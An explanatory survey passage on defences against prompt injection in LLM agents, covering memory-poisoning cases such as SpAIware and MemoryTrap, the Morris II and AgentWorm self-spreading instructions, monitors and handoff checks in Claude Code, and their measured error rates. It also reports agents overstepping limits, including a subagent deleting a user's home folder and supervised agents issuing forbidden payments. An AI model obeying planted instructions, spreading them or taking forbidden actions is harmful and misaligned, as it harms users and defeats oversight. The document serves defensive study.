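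The smaller loss with stronger models suggests that part of the cost comes from badly written programs, which better models should reduce.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the data tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a program changes it because of a secret, such as a bank balance, but not when the program leaves it unchanged because of that secret, even though the unchanged value reveals just as much. CaMeL also reruns failed programs in a loop outside the interpreter, and repeated failures can leak a secret bit by bit. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked security proofs. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL run without its policies.

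### When the derived rule is wrong

A model can err by permitting too much or too little. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, measured both errors on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. Their tests included three related defences in which the agent's own model writes the rules, but not ClawGuard or ToolFence.

| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Benign utility |
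|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 676 | 43.8% |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned calls | 435 | 40.1% |
| DRIFT | Planned steps and a checklist of arguments | 214 | 35.7% |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 24.9% |
| CapLite | A plan, with permissions set by code | 0 | 28.1% |

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT use the model's output to decide what to allow, so a mistake in it can let an attack through. A mistake in CaMeL usually makes the task fail, because CaMeL uses the output to decide what to run. With one model, CaMeL had no working program in 68% of cases. Progent's permissions were both too loose and too strict, admitting hundreds of attacks while lowering the agents' benign utility by about 16 points.

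Larger models didn't write safer rules. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest. The largest was also easier to hijack than the smallest without any defense. The largest model in the study had 35 billion parameters, so this may not hold for the strongest current models. ClawGuard let through fewer attacks with stronger models, but those models also resisted more attacks without it.

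CapLite, which Xu and colleagues propose, sets permissions in code instead of leaving them to the model. The code uses each tool's name and description to work out whether the tool changes anything and which arguments are sensitive. The model commits to a list of changes before the agent reads any results. The code then refuses a change unless every recipient, amount and destination appears exactly in the user's request or the user confirms it. If the request were "pay the bill in this file", CapLite would therefore ask the user to confirm the account number.

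No attack succeeded against CapLite, including two kinds that Xu and colleagues designed to defeat it. The guarantee doesn't cover the text of a message, so an attacker could still influence what the agent writes to a legitimate recipient. Agents using CapLite completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agents. Missing confirmations, which counted as failures in the test, caused only 8–12% of the failed tasks. In 43% of the failures on harmless tasks, the model had left a necessary change out of its plan.

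## Injected instructions that survive in memory

CapLite treats the user's request as trusted and whatever the agent reads afterwards as suspect. Long-term memory makes this distinction harder to apply, because the agent starts a task with notes from earlier sessions, and some of them may come from a stranger's email.

Suppose the invoice agent reads an email in March that gives a new bank account number for a regular supplier, and saves the number to memory. In May the user asks it to pay the supplier. The agent retrieves the number and proposes a payment that matches the request. The email is no longer in the context, and the saved number looks like any other note. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes memory attacks that act weeks later, with no detectable anomaly when the agent stores the entry or when it uses it.

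### What agents store

Agents keep several kinds of text between sessions:

- Saved facts and preferences, such as a supplier's account number.
- Summaries of earlier conversations, which a model writes to save space.
- Past cases, which are records of how the agent handled earlier tasks. The agent looks them up when a new task resembles an old one.
- Configuration files, which hold standing instructions, settings and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session).

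An error caused by a case planted in memory can get worse over time because the agent may save its wrong decision as another case to follow, as Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A-MemGuard*.

### ChatGPT's memories and Claude Code's memory files

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Within three months, Johann Rehberger found that a web page or document could make ChatGPT save false memories. One was that the user was 102 years old, according to a press report quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

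Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a more serious version, which Rehberger reported in June 2024. The attack planted a memory that instructed ChatGPT to leak the conversation through image addresses. ChatGPT applied it in every new chat, so one visit to a malicious page exposed everything the user typed from then on. The attack worked in the macOS app, which lacked OpenAI's link check. OpenAI closed the leak in September, but untrusted pages could still write false memories. Rehberger advised users to review their saved memories regularly.

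In 2026 researchers at Cisco disclosed MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code. Claude Code keeps notes in memory files, and the version they tested loaded the first 200 lines into the system prompt, which holds the model's basic instructions. Malicious code in a package the user had agreed to install overwrote every project's memory files and changed the user's hooks. In the demonstration, the poisoned agent recommended writing a secret key directly into a project's shared source code and gave no warning. The changes survived new sessions and restarts. A poisoned entry can also spread to other users and subagents, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026).

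Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, so a false entry now carries less authority. It told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine and any scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install.

A filter on what the agent saves would probably have missed this attack, because the package's code changed the files directly. Auto mode's protection of Claude Code's settings files has a similar gap, since it applies to the agent's own edits. Agent Memory Guard, OWASP's tool for the memory-poisoning risk it lists as ASI06, records digital fingerprints of memory entries that should never change and flags any entry that no longer matches its fingerprint. This wouldn't help with ordinary notes, which are supposed to change.

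### Screening an entry before the agent saves it

Agent Memory Guard also scans new entries for injection phrases, secrets and unusual sizes. Help Net Security reports that it caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of 15 harmless samples. Fifteen samples are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Two of the three missed attacks contained access keys slightly longer than the detector's fixed pattern. The rules are public, and the developers have not yet tested the tool against attackers who adapt to the rules.

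*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reports a larger test of Aegis, Karunanidhi's own memory product, which is unrelated to the AEGIS system for intercepting tool calls. Aegis checks an entry's format, then searches for secrets and known injection phrases, and can also ask a language model to classify the entry. The table compares Aegis with other screens on 250 indirect injections and 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks.

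| Screen | Injections caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's trained classifier | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a prompt | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis, fixed rules only | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The 83.2% and 1.5% figures in the paper's abstract come from different versions of Aegis. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone caught more of these injections than the full pipeline that included it, with the same false positive rate. The fixed rules caught injections only because the attacks contained strings that looked like login details, which triggered the secrets detector, so they would miss an injection without such a string.

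The harmless sentences were meant to be a hard test, and no screen flagged more than 4% of ordinary text. Still, an agent using the ProtectAI classifier could have trouble saving notes about security.

### A true preference and a false fact

A user might say, "Always send invoices to Dana before you pay them," and want the agent to follow that instruction in later sessions. A screen that looks for commands might block it. A semantic check could read the conversation, confirm that the user gave the instruction, and allow it.

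That works only if the check can identify who supplied the preference, because a note that the user prefers a certain company reads the same whether the user said so or a hidden instruction planted it. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding such instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to add promotional entries to assistants' memories.

A false fact is harder to catch because it needn't contain an instruction. Karunanidhi tested this on LongMemEval, a benchmark in which an assistant answers questions about a long chat history. A model wrote 360 false memories for 120 questions, such as that the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. Aegis accepted all 360. The false memories made up only 1.2% of those stored, but the assistant's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, partly because they were worded like the questions and so ranked highly in searches.

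The only thing wrong with the entry is the number, so a better detector wouldn't solve this problem. To reject the entry, the checker would need the user's actual playlist count. Comparing the entry with the user's task doesn't help either, because a false answer is as relevant to the task as a true one.

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, found a similar pattern in what models save. Motwani simulated a back-office assistant over 60 sessions, using six current models. Outside documents contained false payment details, false contacts or standing instructions, and a user request on the same topic followed up to 40 sessions later. Llama 4 Maverick saved something from every document, while the other five models saved something from 12% of the bluntly worded documents and 53% of the plainly worded ones. Caution also kept some models from saving genuine details. GPT-6 Luna saved none of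 eight genuine payment accounts, and Claude Haiku 5.5 saved three.

Some memory entries become harmful only in combination with others or in a later context. *MemPoison* (2026) argues that a filter that screens entries as they are written to memory must either admit these or block useful information that looks the same.

### Keeping a record of where entries came from

When an entry's content doesn't show whether it can be trusted, its origin may help. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that records which agent wrote each entry, how the entry arrived, how much the system trusted the agent at the time, and every later change. An operator can then isolate everything that one agent wrote. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a fuller record, with a signature, a link back to the user's request, rules for retrieval and an expiry date. *MemSentry* (2026) assigns trust scores by origin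 before an entry is stored, giving an unverified outside source 0 and a verified one 0.5.

These labels help only if they stay attached when software copies or rewrites an entry. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a coding assistant with the false claim that a project had moved to the MongoDB database. The assistant rejected the claim when it came from the web, a low-trust source, but always accepted it from a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data. The attack failed when the claim kept its original low-trust label as it passed through the tool. However, the assistant also rejected a true correction from a low-trust source.

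Motwani's software periodically combined notes on the same topic, which caused another problem. In one version, if it merged the user's statement of an account number with an untrusted note, the result became untrusted and got an expiry date, so the user's own instruction could disappear. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries apart prevented this. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a stricter separation, in which an entry can become trusted only after the software shows it to the user and the user confirms it. The software then copies the exact text it displayed into a new trusted entry.

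Expiry limits how long a planted entry stays in memory, but it also deletes true facts. In Motwani's work, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. Expiring only the exact text of tool results had no effect on attacks, because the agent's own notes about those results remained.

Origin records also make it possible to clean up after an attack. Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end of each run. Without origin records, 67% to 93% of the planted items that the agent had saved were still in memory, compared with none when the records were used. But the software labelled notes by session, so it could also delete true facts saved in the same session. Agent Memory Guard can restore the whole memory to an earlier snapshot, which would lose any useful entries saved since then.

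Users can delete obvious errors themselves. A user would see that the claim about being 102 years old is false, but probably wouldn't notice one wrong digit in a supplier's account number.

### A-MemGuard: comparing related memories

A-MemGuard checks memories when the agent retrieves them, because a planted entry may look harmful only in relation to a particular task. Wei and colleagues' example is a note to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which seems reasonable until one of them is a phishing attempt. The check has five steps:

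1. The agent retrieves several related memories, four in the main tests.
2. For each memory separately, a model explains how it bears on the request. It then reduces the explanation to a short chain of people, objects or ideas and the relations between them.
3. Another model call compares the chains and writes a consensus plan.
4. The model checks each chain against this plan. If a chain is inconsistent with it, the software drops the memory behind that chain and saves the chain as a "lesson" in a separate store.
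5. The agent plans its action using the remaining memories. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to reconsider it.

The table shows results for an agent that works with health records, under an attack that plants entries directly in its memory. DPR and REALM are methods for searching the memory. Each cell gives the figure without A-MemGuard, then with it.

| Agent | Attack success rate | Accuracy on harmless tasks |
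|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Llama 8B with DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with REALM | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama 8B with REALM | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

Wei and colleagues claim in their abstract that attack success fell by more than 95%. On the health-record agent, that is true only of the retrieval stage, where success fell from 100% to about 2%. Completed attacks fell by 64% to 94%. They also call the loss of usefulness minimal, but accuracy fell by about ten points or more in two of the four set-ups.

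A-MemGuard reduced completed attacks by much less on a separate question-answering test, for example from 48.1% to 42.9% with Llama and DPR, although accuracy on harmless questions rose in three of the four set-ups. It cut the success rate of an attack that planted memory entries through ordinary-looking queries from about two-thirds to one-quarter. It also roughly doubled token use on the health-record tasks, from 3,600 to 7,800.

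The consensus check works better when the agent retrieves more memories. In tests with Llama and DPR, retrieving eight instead of two lowered attack success from 42.1% to 4.3% and raised accuracy. But if an agent has only one note about a supplier's bank account, there is nothing to compare it with. The version of A-MemGuard adapted in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check in such cases.

A-MemGuard also relies on most memories being genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the store with false entries that agree with each other, because these become the consensus. Even without an attack, A-MemGuard might discard a genuine new account number because it disagrees with several older notes.

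*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) addresses flooding by using metadata to check whether a group of retrieved entries came from the same writers, within a short period or in similar circumstances. It uses a model only for borderline groups. Across 48 test conditions, median recall rose from 30% to 100%, with an upper bound of about 8.2% on the average false positive rate. This method suits coordinated attacks, but a single email with a false account number may leave no such pattern.

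### Ranking entries by origin

Aegis also uses origin during retrieval. It ranks memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question, their trust score and several smaller factors. The trust score is 0 for untrusted entries and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. Other factors being equal, an untrusted entry ranks below a trusted one only if its advantage in similarity is less than

0.7 × *w*_t / *w*_s,

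where *w*_t is the weight on trust and *w*_s is the weight on similarity. At the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the limit is 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had almost no effect, and accuracy was 31.7% instead of 30%.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. But in a separate test with no attack, where the true answers came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the new weights pushed all those answers out of the search results.

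Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work well here, because an attacker's advantage in similarity is about as large as the normal differences between memories. The experiment tried only two settings, but the formula makes the conclusion plausible for this kind of store. Reserving a limited share of the search results for untrusted entries might avoid both problems, but Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested this.

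### Limiting what an untrusted memory can do

An agent can use an untrusted memory in a draft without letting it control a payment. Motwani tested two ways to apply this distinction. In one, the model saw each entry's origin and trust label but could ignore them. In the other, the software enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory couldn't start an action and a value the user had stated took priority. If an action depended on an untrusted value, the software showed the user the value and its source and required confirmation. Once confirmed, the value counted as the user's own statement and didn't expire.

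The table shows the attack success rate for each model. With enforcement, the simulated user approved a false value one time in ten.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

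Labels alone were nearly enough for four models. When the models had both a trusted and an untrusted value and used one of them, they used the trusted value in all 990 cases. The danger was mainly in requests where the agent had only an untrusted value. Llama used that value almost every time, and GPT-6.1 Terra used it about two-thirds of the time. A developer who relies on labels therefore depends on the model's behaviour, which may change with an update.

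Without an attack, enforcement lowered the share of requests completed without involving the user from between 89% and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model. The drop came mainly from 15 outside facts across the 105 requests, because the agent had to ask the user one question or get one confirmation the first time it relied on each fact. An agent that learns many new outside facts would interrupt its user more often.

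Showing labels without enforcing them disrupted the cautious models more. The two Claude models and Gemini completed only 70% to 75% of requests without the user's help. Nearly half of their exchanges with the user were about details the user had already given, because merging had made the earlier answers untrusted again.

Motwani's planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, though enforcement doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. It does depend on the user's answers. When the simulated user approved half of the false values, attack success on Llama rose to 15.3%. The simulated user always knew the correct value when the agent asked for it, but a real user confirming a supplier's new account number might look it up in the same email the attacker used to plant it.

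## Instructions that spread from one agent to another

A false account number in an agent's memory misleads the agent that saved it. If that agent also works with others, the number can reach agents that never read the attacker's email. Suppose a company has one agent that reads mail and another that pays suppliers. The number could travel by three routes:

- In a message, the mail agent tells the payment agent that the supplier has a new account.
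- In a document, the mail agent updates a shared list of suppliers, and the payment agent reads the list a week later.
- In delegated work, the mail agent asks another agent to correct the supplier's details and pay the outstanding invoice.

In each case, the payment agent reads text that the company's own agent wrote. The text needn't contain any of the attacker's wording, so a filter that looks for injection phrases may find nothing. The request is also the kind the payment agent is meant to carry out.

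Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, describe a similar failure in a system with an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task and collects the results. A compliance agent reads a tool result containing an instruction to approve everything, then sends an approval to the orchestrator, which passes it on without rechecking it. A filter on outside content can stop this only when the compliance agent reads the tool result.

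*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested whether a group of agents can catch a bad instruction by checking each other's reasoning. It used two medical systems in which several agents discuss a case before deciding. Collaboration didn't consistently protect these systems, and existing defences missed injections that resembled ordinary clinical text.

### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in a laboratory that an injected instruction could copy itself from one AI email assistant to the next. They called it Morris II, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the internet in 1988.

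The email assistants used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software stores past emails and gives the model the most relevant ones when it drafts a new message. The software also stores the attacker's email. When it later retrieves that email, the model follows the instructions in it and adds private details from the user's other emails to the draft, along with a copy of the instructions. The recipient's assistant then stores that message, and the process can repeat.

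The researchers built the assistants and filled them with public emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Each compromised assistant spread the attack to a new one about once in every five emails it generated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a test of 20 handoffs in which the copying and the data leak kept working nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the 2025 conference version of the study, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), each compromised assistant reached 20 others within one to three days.

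These results show that such a worm is possible, but the attack required an assistant that stored and retrieved incoming mail automatically, and in some versions a user had to send the draft. The private details went to the next recipients, not back to the attacker. Nobody released the worm on a public email system.

### A guardrail that looks for copying

Cohen and colleagues also proposed a guardrail, the Virtual Donkey, which compares each draft with every email the model received, using three standard measures of word overlap. High overlap suggests a worm, because this kind of worm has to reproduce its own text and ordinary replies seldom repeat much of an earlier email. A small statistical classifier uses the highest score on each measure to determine whether to warn the user, who can still send the draft. The check requires no additional calls to a language model.

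The researchers made 10,000 drafts, half of them with the worm among the retrieved emails, and tested the guardrail on 30% of the drafts. With a threshold chosen to catch every worm, the guardrail caught them all and flagged 1.5% of harmless drafts. At the default threshold, it still caught every worm but flagged 2.8% of harmless drafts.

The guardrail is only partly robust against unfamiliar worms, although Cohen and colleagues call it robust. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.0 with 20 jailbreak phrases that it hadn't seen in training, but between 0.79 and 0.97 on a different collection of emails, Hillary Clinton's. They acknowledge that the guardrail may be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which they didn't test. The guardrail also has little to detect when an agent passes on a false instruction in its own words, as the mail agent does with the account number.

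### How much of the spread a check has to stop

A check can end an outbreak without catching every message, because the spread dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise compromise 20 others, as in the 2025 version of the worm study, the check must catch more than 95% of the attempts.

The calculation changes when a system contains different kinds of agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives an example with invented numbers. Each compromised agent with network access compromises, on average, *a* = 0.75 others of its kind and *b* = 0.40 more isolated agents. Each compromised isolated agent compromises *c* = 0.55 networked agents and *d* = 0.45 of its own kind. Neither group could sustain the spread alone, because *a* and *d* are both below one. Together they can, because the condition for this is

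*bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*),

and here 0.22 is greater than 0.1375. If a check stopped half of the attacks passing from networked to isolated agents, *b* would fall to 0.20 and *bc* to 0.11, and the spread would die out. A check with a 50% miss rate could therefore be enough if it covered the right channel. This wouldn't help against an attacker who sent the original message to every agent at once.

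The check has to stop an instruction from being copied to other agents as well as block its immediate harm. The same paper describes AgentWorm, a test on OpenClaw with five models and 2,250 trials. A message got an agent to change its own startup configuration and pass the instruction to other agents. The whole attack succeeded in 63% of trials. A filter on commands could block the harmful command while the instruction stayed in the configuration and kept spreading. The agent would appear to work normally until someone gave it more permissions.

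Warnings in the agent's prompt lowered the success rate from 65% to 37% at best. A temporary sandbox, which kept the agent from changing its permanent configuration, reduced complete infections to zero. But none of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations in the study's survey had the sandbox switched on.

### Defences in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy tested four defences in a system that analyses financial documents:

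- **Signing:** each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of where it came from.
- **Sanitizing:** a filter at every agent's boundary checks the format and length of messages, and a small classifier looks for instructions.
- **Tool limits:** each agent can use only the tools its role requires.
- **Anomaly detection:** a monitor flags unexpected recipients or patterns of messages.

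The table shows attack success rates by entry point. The last column covers attacks that manipulate how the orchestrator assigns work, combines results or stops a task.

| Defence | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitizing | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool limits | 34% | 31% | 16% |
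| Anomaly detection | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing worked surprisingly well, given that a compromised agent can still sign its own messages. The record of origin may have helped, or the test may have used messages sent under another agent's name. The sanitizer's result is also odd, because it read every message between agents but had no effect on attacks through them.

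Paul and Nandy report that all four defences together cut overall attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%, although their rates for the separate categories average about 3.2%. They used 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a fixed set of attacks. The sanitizer's classifier had a false positive rate of 2.3%. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one message in about 30% of harmless 15-message workflows.

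*LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes an earlier proposal by Lee and Tiwari to tag everything an agent writes, so that the next agent can tell it apart from a user's request. Claude Code addresses the same problem with a separate check when one agent gives work to another.

### Claude Code's checks on delegated work

Claude Code's main agent can give part of a task to a subagent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the subagent works in its own context window and returns only a summary. This keeps most of what the subagent reads out of the main agent's context, but the main agent also sees less of the evidence behind the summary.

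In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier that approves actions also checks the handoff before a subagent starts and after it finishes. The first check is necessary because, inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the classifier would treat anything in it as fully authorised. Before the subagent starts, the classifier can still distinguish the main agent's instructions from the user's.

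Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, "Find out why the nightly tests are failing."

1. The main agent suspects some old databases and drafts a task for a subagent: delete the old test databases on the shared server and run the tests again.
2. The classifier compares this task with the developer's request. The developer asked for an explanation, not a deletion, so the classifier should block the handoff. Without this check, the subagent's classifier would read the deletion as a direct order from the user.
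3. The main agent writes a narrower task: read the logs and recent changes, and report the cause. The classifier allows it.
4. The subagent reads a web page about the error. The page contains a planted instruction to change where the project downloads its software, and the subagent edits a project file accordingly. The classifier doesn't check ordinary project edits beforehand.
5. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history of actions and its final report. It should notice that a subagent with the job of finding a cause has changed a download address.
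6. Claude Code puts a security warning above the report and gives both to the main agent, which can inspect and undo the edit.

The second check is necessary because a harmless task can go wrong after the handoff, as in step 4. It adds a warning to the report rather than discarding it. Anthropic doesn't explain this choice, but it seems sensible, because discarding the report after a false alarm would waste all the subagent's work, and the main agent may need the report to find out what to repair.

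However, the warning comes too late to stop irreversible actions, so Claude Code relies on the classifier to review individual actions while the subagent runs. The report can also contain planted text, which enters the main agent's context below the warning. The protection then depends on the main agent heeding the warning.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, if the classifier is unavailable for the second check, the report arrives with a note telling the main agent to verify the work. Claude Code is stricter about actions, which it blocks if the classifier gives no verdict. Auto mode also suspends any rule that would let subagents start without review. Since version 2.1.222, the classifier has also reviewed messages that Claude sends to other agents, but its default rules allow messages between agents working together in the same session. Anthropic's published error rates for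 auto mode don't show how well the two handoff checks work.

### Losing the user's limits over several handoffs

Delegation can cause harm without an attacker. In July 2026, a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home folder. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and tests how often agents lose track of what the user has forbidden.

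Their benchmark has 600 office tasks with no injected instructions. In one, the user wants the agents to check and prepare supplier payments but to issue nothing without approval. The agents have tools for both preparing and issuing payments. A supervisor might tell another agent to "handle this week's supplier payments", and that agent might then issue them. Each message seems to follow from the one before it, so a check that compares only neighbouring messages could approve them all.

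Forbidden actions occurred in no more than 1% of tasks with a single agent, 2.7% with one level of supervisors, and 19.8% with three levels. Systems with more levels also had more agents and handoffs, so depth alone may not explain the increase. Networks of equal agents without a supervisor took forbidden actions in less than 1% of tasks, but they completed 86% of tasks, compared with 97% for the supervised systems. Even with a strong lead agent, forbidden actions occurred in 12.5% of tasks when its subordinates used weaker models, compared with 0.6% when every agent used the strong model.

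*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "transitive delegation problem" for what happens when a task passes through several agents. Each agent shortens or rewords the task, and the last one calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can confirm that the call is genuine but not that the user wanted it.

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first compares every proposed call with the user's original request. It reduced forbidden actions with every set of models they tried and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. The second passes a list of permissions down the chain of agents, and each agent can only narrow it. This blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points.

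The second remedy can still stop an attack. *DelegateGuard* (2026) uses the same principle, with code outside the model enforcing the permissions. In its example, a subordinate agent may format a confidential contract clause and return it to the user. An injected instruction tells the agent to send the clause to an outside address, but the code blocks the transfer because that address isn't on the agent's permission list. The results from *MasDrift* suggest that the hard part is writing lists that give each agent enough permission to do its work.

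When the main agent delegates a task, Claude Code's first check compares that task with the user's request. If a subagent delegated again, the nearest "user message" would be the main agent's version of the request, which might already leave out a limit the user set.

### Harm divided among agents

Even checking each action against the original request can miss harm that no single action causes. One agent might copy customer records into a report for internal use. Another, assigned to keep a business partner informed, might then share the folder that contains the report. Each agent did something it was allowed to do, but the partner now has the customer records. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) calls this "authority laundering" and notes that the combined result might have failed a direct comparison with what the user wanted.

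To detect it, a check needs a record that covers both agents. Claude Code's return check reviews one subagent's full history, so it could connect two steps by the same subagent but might not connect steps by different subagents. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system that keeps a record for the whole session. The system compares each request with earlier actions and refuses combinations that a policy prohibits, so someone has to identify the dangerous combinations in advance.

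A separate part of Muruaga's system compares requests with the delegated task. It cut destructive outcomes from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The system's authorisation checks took under a millisecond, but its utility on AgentDojo was 8.6 points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in the other.

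## What false alarms and misses cost, compared across the systems

The table compares the main systems. The error figures come from each system's own developers.

| System | What it reads | What it can do | Public error figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizer | User's task, tool description, arguments | Rewrite arguments | Attack success of 18.2% on AgentDojo |
| Sanitizer | User's task, tool result | Rewrite the result | Missed 0.47% of injections, with no false alarms |
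| PromptGuard 2 | Incoming text | Block the text | Caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate |
| AlignmentCheck | User's request, agent's reasoning and actions | Halt the agent | Caught 83% of attacks at a 2.5% false positive rate |
| Claude Code auto mode | User's messages, tool calls | Block, then ask after repeated blocks | False positive rate of 0.4%; missed 17% of overeager actions |
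| Codex Auto-review | Request to leave the sandbox, shortened transcript | Block | Approved 99.1% of requests that staff had approved; missed 9.7% of overeager actions |
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | User's goal, metadata about the action | Block | None |
| ChatGPT's Safe Url | Web address | Block or warn | None |
| ClawGuard | Tool call, rules for the task | Block, ask or hide secrets | Attack success of 5.4% to 10.5% through skills and MCP tools |
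| ToolFence | Tool call, permissions for the task | Block | Attack success of 0% to 29.4% with one model |
| Aegis (memory) | Text the agent wants to save | Block | Caught 83.2% of injections; flagged 3.5% of hard harmless sentences |
| A-MemGuard | Related memories | Drop a memory | Attack success of 6.4% to 36.2% on health records |

### Why the figures don't form a ranking

Auto-review refused 0.9% of requests and auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of calls, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because some of Auto-review's refusals may have been correct. OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate also covers only the actions that need to leave the sandbox. Across all of Codex's actions, Trębacz and colleagues give an approval rate of 99.93%.

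An attack success rate doesn't measure the miss rate either. The Sanitizer missed 0.47% of injections, yet no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, presumably because the agent ignored the few that got through. Benchmark designers also choose which attacks to include, so a benchmark rate can't show what share of harmful actions would get through in ordinary use.

A low false positive rate means little without the miss rate. When Wu and colleagues tested approval systems on 102 safe commands, Qwen3Guard, a content-safety model, wrongly blocked none of them, but it also failed to block any of the dangerous commands. The other existing systems with a reported false positive rate blocked between 2.0% and 15.7% of the safe commands.

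The measured false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts are used for testing. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) added a new injection detector to an existing set of detectors. This caused no extra false alarms on a collection of 56 harmless texts, but raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on another collection of 339. The second collection is harder because its harmless prompts contain words that are common in attacks. The first is also too small to be reassuring, since a detector that wrongly flags 3% of harmless texts would still have about an 18% chance of flagging none of 56.

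A classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose is a poor guide to its rate on the text that tools return. Liu found that one ProtectAI classifier flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of harmless tool results on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench. Another classifier, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to the message "Password updated." Classifiers with many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to have many on the other, so developers can measure this problem in advance. Detection rates were much less consistent between the two.

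### Three coding agents on the same tasks

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts that Ji and colleagues had used to test auto mode. They also ran 244 AgentDojo cases. Codex doesn't normally require approval for commands that change something inside the sandbox, but they set it to do so.

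| Product | Misses, ambiguous tasks | False blocks, ambiguous tasks | False blocks, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 0.7% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 13% |

On the ambiguous tasks, none of the three products blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Claude Code's false positive rate was 0.4% on the work of Anthropic's staff, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of task.

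The checkers lacked information that the benchmark's scoring relied on. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so a careful person could have approved them too.

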